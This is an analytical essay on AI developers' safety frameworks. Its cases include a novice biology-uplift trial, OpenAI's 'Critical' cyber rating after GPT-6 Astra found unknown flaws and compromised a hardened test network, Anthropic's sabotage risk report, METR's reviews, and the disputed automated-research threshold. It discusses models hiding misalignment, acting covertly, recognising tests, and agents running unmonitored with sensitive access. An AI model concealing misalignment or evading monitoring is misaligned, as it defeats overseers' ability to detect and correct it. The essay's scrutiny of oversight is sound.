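The most direct way to resolve the grey zone in biology is to watch novices work in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, helped pay for the study, so it is probably the ambiguous trial Anthropic meant. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had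 used AI.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so. Because almost everyone failed, the trial had little chance of finding a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for AI's effect runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

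Other results were more favorable to AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model they chose after the fact and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

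A developer eager to release a model could accurately quote the 5.2 and 6.6 percent, while a critic could just as accurately quote the 21 steps out of 22. The fairest reading is probably that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help, and that a very large effect on tasks like these is unlikely. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because participants got only four hours of training in using AI and might have got more out of the models with practice.

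Even a numerical threshold would not have settled the question. Karnofsky's example sets the threshold at a success rate of more than 10 percent. By a standard calculation, four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 13 percent, which could be above or below that threshold. The trial also didn't measure the success rate in Karnofsky's example, because the researchers supplied the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into one project.

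A larger trial would reduce the statistical uncertainty. Researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had, for a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. But a larger trial takes longer to recruit and run, and this one was already too slow to keep up with new models. Cells take time to grow, novices need repeated attempts, and researchers then have to assess the samples and analyze the data. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. When the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session, Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6.

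A developer could avoid this by holding its model back until a trial finished, but that would delay every important release by months, and a competitor's model might make the result irrelevant in the meantime. If the developer releases first, the trial can only inform decisions about later models, and the model on sale remains in the grey zone.

### Cyber capability

OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about hacking in 2026 but reached an answer in under a month. Its highest capability rating, "Critical", requires safeguards during development as well as at release. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general instruction.

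On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model had the capability. The model had scored 100 percent on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that had not been publicly known. In separate expert assessments, it broke through the defenses of a hardened browser and operating system.

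A model that finds an unpublished software flaw is unlikely to have relied on leaked answers. The software's maintainers can also check whether the flaw is real, and OpenAI said it was reporting the two flaws to them. Biology questions don't provide comparable evidence, because a correct answer about a laboratory protocol doesn't show that a novice could follow the protocol.

Three months later, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested OpenAI's models on its hardest simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute had not deliberately planted a way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6 Astra compromised the network in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and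 cost $168. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The results also fit OpenAI's decision to rate an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, since that model failed every attempt. In April, the best model had completed an attack on an easier, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses three limits of the result: the institute tested the model with its safeguards off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards is appropriate for measuring capability, though it shows little about what the public could do with the released product. The missing defenders and the head start matter more, because OpenAI's threshold refers to "hardened" targets and does not specify how well defended they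 must be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by an outside security company, found that the model solved 39 percent of the company's hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its elite ones. Someone who wanted to resist the "Critical" rating could have argued that only the elite challenges counted as hardened.

Some interpretation therefore remains, but much less than in biology. In a simulated network, testers can let a model attempt something close to the dangerous act without hurting anyone, then check the logs to see whether it succeeded. They don't need novices or living cells. Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, before its release, so the evidence was ready while the model was still current. Another competent body with the same access could repeat the runs, and a court could probably understand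 the result.

OpenAI still controls that access, because outsiders can't switch off a model's safeguards themselves. The institute also confirmed something that OpenAI had already admitted against its own interest. A harder case would be a developer that rated its model below "Critical" and then learned that the institute had used the model to break into a hardened network. The developer could dispute whether the network was hardened enough, but it could not plausibly claim that nobody knew what the model could do. A developer that denied a biological capability could make that claim, and it would often be true.

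The same promise is therefore more useful in some domains than in others. A commitment about hacking can rely on a demonstration, provided outsiders have a right to carry one out. With a commitment about biology, it will be unclear much of the time whether the model has the dangerous capability, and the commitment's value then depends mostly on whether the developer must take precautions in the meantime. The threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic and METR dispute, is closer to biology in this respect.

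## How developers decide whether safeguards are adequate

A developer that takes precautions in the grey zone still has to decide how much protection is enough. Frontier safety frameworks usually make this a second condition, allowing the developer to release a dangerous model if its safeguards are adequate. Outsiders will generally find this condition harder to verify than the first. One success can show that a model has a dangerous capability, as when GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws in real software. But safeguards are adequate only if both current and future attackers keep failing to get past them.

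Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get weapons advice out of a model with filters, and fail every time. By a standard calculation, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from their failures and share what works. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it expects its protections against weapons misuse to remain good enough, but that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

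Outsiders also see little of the safeguards themselves. Publishing exactly how a developer's filters work, or how its model weights are secured, would help people get around those protections. Developers also withhold information for commercial reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. That assessment was about research automation, but details of internal monitoring or security could raise the same concern.

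A developer can be wrong about which safeguards it has in place. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's risk assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier. The company retroactively worsened its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders could not have found the gap by reading the policy alone.

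Adequacy also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is a judgment. Two experts might agree that a set of filters will let one dangerous attacker through every ten years, but only one might tolerate that for a technology with large benefits. Even with every file in the company, a court couldn't decide who was right unless the promise included a limit on acceptable risk. More access would therefore reduce secrecy without resolving this disagreement.

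### Listing controls or requiring a result

A developer can write the condition as a list of controls or as a result that the safeguards must achieve. Similarly, a building rule might require a sprinkler every four meters or require that everyone can get out of a burning building in three minutes. An inspector can count the sprinklers, but sprinklers may be the wrong protection for a building full of batteries. The three-minute rule still applies to that building, but somebody has to judge whether a drill shows what would happen in a real fire.

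A list of required controls for model weights might say that two people must approve every copy. An auditor can check this against the access logs without judging how dangerous the model is or how skilled thieves are. But attackers will look for a route that the list doesn't cover, and staff may focus on the listed controls at the expense of others. Anthropic's security work in 2025 concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Weights are very large files, so these limits make them slow to steal. Some people at the company later worried that this focus had drawn effort away from ordinary security work.

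When a commitment requires a result instead of listing specific safeguards, the developer can change its safeguards as attacks change, and it can't excuse a useless one by pointing out that it was on the list. But the developer also has much more room to interpret the commitment in its own favor.

Anthropic has moved from listing specific safeguards toward stating the results they must achieve over three major versions of its policy. The 2023 version said that under ASL-3 security, non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the model weights, and an appendix listed specific security measures. The October 2024 version relied more on the result. It required Anthropic to judge itself well protected against most attackers, and it named several kinds, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. Anthropic would still model threats, follow recognized security frameworks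 and plan audits, but it had more freedom over individual controls.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since amended four times, recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe. For weapons that someone with a basic technical education could make, the argument must show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing it. The policy says this will "likely require" measures such as restrictions on the model's behavior and precautions against opportunistic theft. A developer could presumably leave out one of these measures if the argument was strong enough without it.

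These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally. Its own promise on these weapons, to keep its ASL-3 protections or better, is closer to the old approach. For instance, its filters must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to stop users from tricking its models into giving dangerous help. This promise is fairly easy to check, because an auditor with access to both the old and new filters could run the same attacks against each. However, filters that were good enough for a 2025 model may not be good enough for a much stronger one.

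Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which safeguards future models will need. This is a reasonable argument against committing to a long list now, since a developer that guessed wrong would have to waste effort on unnecessary safeguards or break its promise. But Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Drug approval works roughly this way, in that the company argues that its drug is safe and a regulator can reject it. Until AI has such a regulator, Anthropic both writes the argument and decides whether it is strong enough.

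### Employees who might steal the model

Whether safeguards meet a standard can depend on how the developer interprets one phrase, as happened with Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard. The 2024 policy included employees among the people who should be unable to steal the weights, but staff disagreed about what this meant. Some thought it covered even a sophisticated technical employee with authorized access to the weights, while others thought Anthropic was aiming for less. According to one later estimate from inside the company, Anthropic would probably have met the narrower standard even without its limits on outgoing data, but meeting the wider one was unrealistic in the time available.

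On 14 May 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the policy, which excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard must protect against. Eight days later, it activated the standard and released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic described the change as minor. According to a summary that month by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, the company reasoned that stolen weights were not a large part of the risks the standard was meant to address. A beginner seeking help with a weapon would be more likely to misuse the public product than to recruit an Anthropic engineer to steal the weights. The danger from a model that could do a junior researcher's work did not depend mainly on theft either.

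Greenblatt thought the change might be large. The standard no longer covered theft by anyone with access to systems that process model weights, and outsiders didn't know how many employees that was. Criminal hackers, whom the standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is weak against its own staff may be weak against hackers too. The change also removed a simple way for employees to notice that the company was falling short, which was to ask how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Greenblatt also objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement just before having to meet it.

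The disagreement among staff supports Anthropic's case for clarifying the text. But Anthropic could have clarified it in either direction, and the wider reading would probably have forced the company to delay the model, release it without meeting the standard, or argue that the model didn't need the standard yet. Anthropic may well have been right that insiders mattered little for this risk. Even so, the critics' main complaint stands, because Anthropic decided who counted as an attacker when a wide definition would have caused it the most difficulty. A security audit could not have corrected this, since auditors would have tested the company against whichever list of attackers the policy contained at the time.

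In its 2026 policy, Anthropic returns to the risk from insiders at the threshold for automated research. It recommends safeguards that would stop even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, including worrying behavior by staff. This would make abuse easier to detect, but a commitment to detect abuse is weaker than a commitment to prevent it.

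### Twelve frameworks compared

Other developers leave themselves at least as much discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve companies' policies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for each of the 780 scores.

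In an assessment of twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent. On the part of the assessment that covers safeguards, the median was 21 percent and the best combined score was also 54 percent. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by doing what competitors have already agreed to do, although they would still miss nearly half the marks.

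The scores depend on a demanding benchmark that Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, had helped propose earlier that year. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their findings about wording are more useful here than the percentages, because a reader can check those findings against the policies without accepting the scoring system.

The benchmark scores companies on how well they state the greatest risk they will accept, in terms of its probability and severity, and all twelve scored below 25 percent. They often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which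 could let standards fall across the industry. The dispute over OpenAI's reading of its own cyber safeguards shows that such ambiguities can matter in practice.

Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance. For the risk that people lose control of an AI system, they mostly described open research questions. Nobody can show that a developer has broken such a promise until the dangerous model is nearly ready. By then the developer knows what good safeguards would cost and can choose cheaper ones without contradicting anything it has written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this discretion may be practical when the technology is so uncertain.

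One proposed compromise between requiring specific safeguards and requiring a result is to pair a measurable sign of risk with a measurable sign that the safeguards work. For example, if a model passed a certain biology test, the developer could release it only if professional testers failed to get dangerous help from it in 500 hours of trying. The developer could use any safeguards it liked, and an auditor could still check the outcome. But the outcome would depend heavily on the choice of testers, because a developer that hired weak ones could pass with weak safeguards.

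The study scores companies' written policies, not their conduct. A company would get little credit for adding protections that its policy didn't clearly require, as developers did for biology in 2025, and no penalty for ignoring an excellent policy. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for a policy that the company replaced two months later. But the scores do measure how much an outsider could hold a company to, which was very little for the median company.

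### A safety argument under review

The best-documented "strong argument" so far is Anthropic's case on misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. In a practice report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low, though "not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

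Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with eight main claims. Some are about what the models can do, such as the claim that they are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Others are about what the models are inclined to do, such as the claim that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across many situations without Anthropic having noticed. Anthropic bases this second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training methods designed to produce bad behavior, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. The remaining claims mostly concern safeguards, such as monitoring what models do inside the company.

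Anthropic is least confident about its safeguards in the worst case, where a model has hidden misalignment. It thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe then. Its conclusion that risk is low therefore depends heavily on the models being well behaved or not very capable of causing harm in secret. Anthropic says it could be wrong about this, because models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, those abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

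When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this case for METR in October, their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists among the public version's topics an instance of agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

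The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own account, so it cannot establish how well the monitoring works. But it is an example of an outsider agreeing with a company's risk rating while rejecting much of the argument for it. Anthropic could truthfully report that METR agreed the risk was low, and readers might wrongly conclude that METR had found the safeguards adequate.

Anthropic's 2026 policy says that a case against sabotage may at first be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations", but will need more evidence about monitoring and the models' inclinations as the risk becomes harder to rule out. This is sensible, since elaborate protection against a model that couldn't do much damage would achieve little. But the policy gives no date or test score at which the simple argument stops being enough, so Anthropic decides that as well.

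In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra doubts that outside checks on such arguments can achieve much yet. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. For example, a model may do well on tests of good behavior because it learned in training to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that scientists with no stake in the company can judge it.

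In its October review, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, so imprecise claims can still be criticized. METR agreed that risk was low, but only for the models of July 2026. More capable models could make that conclusion wrong even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

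## The dispute over Anthropic's automated research threshold

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic warns that if AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, all the other dangers in the policy could develop very quickly. This trigger has the fullest public record of how a developer interpreted it. Anthropic redefined the threshold several times, METR reviewed two of the company's judgments about it, and the company described it to investors while preparing to sell shares. In November 2026, Anthropic told those investors that it had met the threshold, one day after judging that its newest model had not.

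### Staff surveys and the February report

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. It would reach the higher level if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, a measure that combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Under the policy at the time, doubt about whether a model had reached either level counted in favor of precautions.

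To judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. This was quicker than the most direct test, which would be to give the model a junior researcher's job for several months. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. It nonetheless prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, citing compliance with its policy. Sabotage by AI systems inside the company was the main danger it associated with the lower level. Anthropic had also taken a precaution over biology in 2025, and in both cases it did so without conceding that the trigger had occurred.

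Later that month, Anthropic replaced the policy and published its first Risk Report under the new one. It argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this claim.

Much of METR's criticism was about the survey. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A larger survey would have measured staff opinion more precisely, but the staff could still all be wrong in the same direction. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked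 the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic did not yet have that evidence when it made its decision in February. METR therefore confirmed that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but not that its method was reliable. It recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning.

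### What the test requires

Anthropic revised this threshold twice after version 3.0 of the policy, the February rewrite. It described the changes in version 3.1, from April, as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it would judge automated research. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, contains the test that Anthropic later said it had met.

A developer can meet the July threshold in either of two ways. Its models may be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Otherwise, AI progress must have accelerated dramatically, which requires all of the following:

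1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline pace. The new pace must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be double the fastest pace that the company has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to causes like more staff or more computing power.
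3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power normally triples every year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two ordinary years would multiply effective scale by 9 × 9, so doubling the pace would require growth of about 81-fold in a year, rather than 18-fold.

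Researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive to achieve this. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates more cautiously that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling the speed takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times as much labor, or perhaps ten times after several months, when the easiest ideas will already be gone.

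This makes staff surveys even harder to interpret. A company whose researchers correctly reported that AI had doubled their output would probably still be well below the threshold. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October 2026, staff put the average speedup from the best internal model at about 12 times, which Cotra points out is surprisingly close to the estimate of 10. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the staff who voted probably did not distinguish carefully between a factor of 5 and a factor of 12.

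The July revision compares the pace of progress with the earlier pace, rather than with what it would be without AI. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and that the tools keep it at ninefold. A ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, so AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and a steady pace might simply continue. The choice is defensible, although a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress without having met the threshold.

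Anthropic made this change one week before the date that its next Risk Report covered. It had likewise narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before having to apply it. The later change probably mattered less, because it excludes cases where the overall pace is steady or falling, and Anthropic's pace appears to have been rising.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published that Risk Report in August, covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems. Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its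 assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

The public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", but the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

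In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold. No available measurement is precise enough to tell those two apart. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, and Anthropic had a reason for rounding down. But a reader would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

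In its November review, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned toward thinking it had not. These positions are compatible, since something can be plausible without being likely. With evidence this uncertain, the outcome depends heavily on the policy's default. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that it was far enough below a threshold, which it could hardly have done at 1.97. Under the 2026 policy, it meets the threshold only "if we determine" that the conditions hold, so the same evidence allowed it to report that it had not met the threshold.

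Anthropic's governing trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's review depended on the company's willingness to take part. Without that review, the public would probably not have learned about the 1.97 figure or the more doubtful sentence in the private report.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

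METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic's research on the same day as its review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October, holding some fifteen interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

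Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported the finding the same day. The main public evidence for it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The table expresses METR's estimates in terms of the policy's example, assuming that ordinary progress is ninefold a year.

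| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Yearly progress if the earlier pace was ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 65-fold (27 to 470) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 22-fold |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | 81-fold (17 to 729) |

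The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range when it changed its assumptions about task difficulty, and it said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

Anthropic's internal data strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores make that much harder to argue, but only Anthropic could supply them. Informed outsiders had expected a smaller speedup. Greenblatt, who had criticized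 the 2025 security change, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. One employee told the evaluators that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but AI help now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, though it was very unsure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

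Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment and was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The estimates seem to meet most of the test. Eighty percent is easily enough for the doubling to be plausibly due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Cotra's argument gives some reason to doubt that research would keep accelerating, because researchers would need more and more help from AI just to maintain the new pace as ideas became harder to find.

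The policy's ambiguous baseline is a bigger problem. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, other changes would have raised the pace to 1.2 without AI. The actual pace is only about 1.7 times that. If the policy's phrase "the rate we'd expect" without AI refers to what the pace would be now without AI, Anthropic was still short of a doubling, but if it refers to a continuation of the old trend, Anthropic was roughly at the threshold.

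The text doesn't settle which reading is right, so two honest people with the same data could disagree about whether the trigger had been met. If the pace must be double what it would have been without AI, asking whether AI caused the doubling is almost redundant, which favors the more lenient reading. But Anthropic wrote that the pace must be double "both" baselines, which suggests that it meant two different things. AI was also helping somewhat before October 2025, so progress during METR's comparison period may have been too fast to serve as a baseline without AI.

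Outsiders cannot investigate this much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid speeding up other developers. Brinsa quotes the evaluators as saying that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, who as Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two executives who decide whether a threshold has been met, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

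Publishing all the evidence would have let other researchers test METR's judgment, but it would not have ended the disagreement, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is unusually strong, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace of research could help its competitors do the same. For the same reason, the evidence is likely to become more secret as the danger grows.

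### What Anthropic told investors

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it filed the first version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it amended twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compared the three versions and the system card, the safety document that accompanied the new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The quotations in this table are from that comparison.

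| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had "in the past not identified" an acceleration until afterward |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
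| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its general pace of improvement |

The last two statements can both be true, because the system card is about one model, while the second amendment is about the pace of progress across several, including some that Anthropic had not yet built. METR (2026) had examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, which fits Anthropic's view that the model was not close to replacing its research staff. But dramatic acceleration refers to the company's overall progress, so a judgment about a single model can't rule it out. Someone who read only the system card could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

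On 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had missed an acceleration while it was happening. This admission is at least as important as the determination, because a developer is supposed to be the party that can observe its own trigger. In the filing, Anthropic explained that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Test scores show that research has sped up only after researchers have done the work that produced those scores. This is presumably why the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as what it observes.

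Relying on expectations allows the company to warn earlier, but it also gives it more freedom over when to do so. Anthropic could have made the same determination in August on the grounds that it expected to pass a factor of two soon. It could also have waited in November for more data. The second amendment does not specify which future models it refers to, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but the redactions prevented it from discussing them.

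It is unclear whether declaring the threshold met in November served Anthropic's interests. The admission was awkward because the company had publicly described the threshold as dangerous. But companies can be liable for misleading investors, so Anthropic had a reason to disclose the risk early. Some investors may also have welcomed the news that its products were improving twice as fast. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the people the policy is supposed to protect would have had to read the prospectus to find out.

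### What changed afterward

The determination committed Anthropic to little new action. Its plan for this threshold includes ambitious research on security, logging of all critical development work, systematic tests of how its models tend to behave, and Risk Reports with outside review. The company also promised to make its internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. None of this requires Anthropic to slow its research. The policy also lists stricter standards, such as protection against theft by well-resourced attackers, but only as recommendations for the industry.

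Anthropic had also started on this plan before it met the threshold. Its published safety roadmap shows that it completed the goal for internal testers on 19 October, more than two months ahead of schedule and three weeks before the determination. One of its security research projects had by then produced a prototype. A good commitment should encourage early preparation, since it would be dangerous to begin this work only once AI progress had doubled. But starting early makes it difficult to attribute any particular safeguard to the determination.

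Outside review is the clearest new obligation, but even that may not have taken effect. Anthropic must have a heavily redacted Risk Report reviewed only if it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that it concludes has crossed this threshold. The November determination rested on models Anthropic had yet to build. On a literal reading, Anthropic had therefore met the threshold without having a highly capable model, and the duty had not yet begun. Its next report is due by about mid-February 2027. Anthropic invited METR to review the last two reports and may well do so again, even if the text doesn't require it.

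In the second amendment, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more. Twenty days later, it paused the general release of new advanced models, a much bigger step than any its plan for automated research called for. But a pause on releases does little to address the main concern behind this threshold, because Anthropic can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

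## When discretion over the trigger makes a promise cheap

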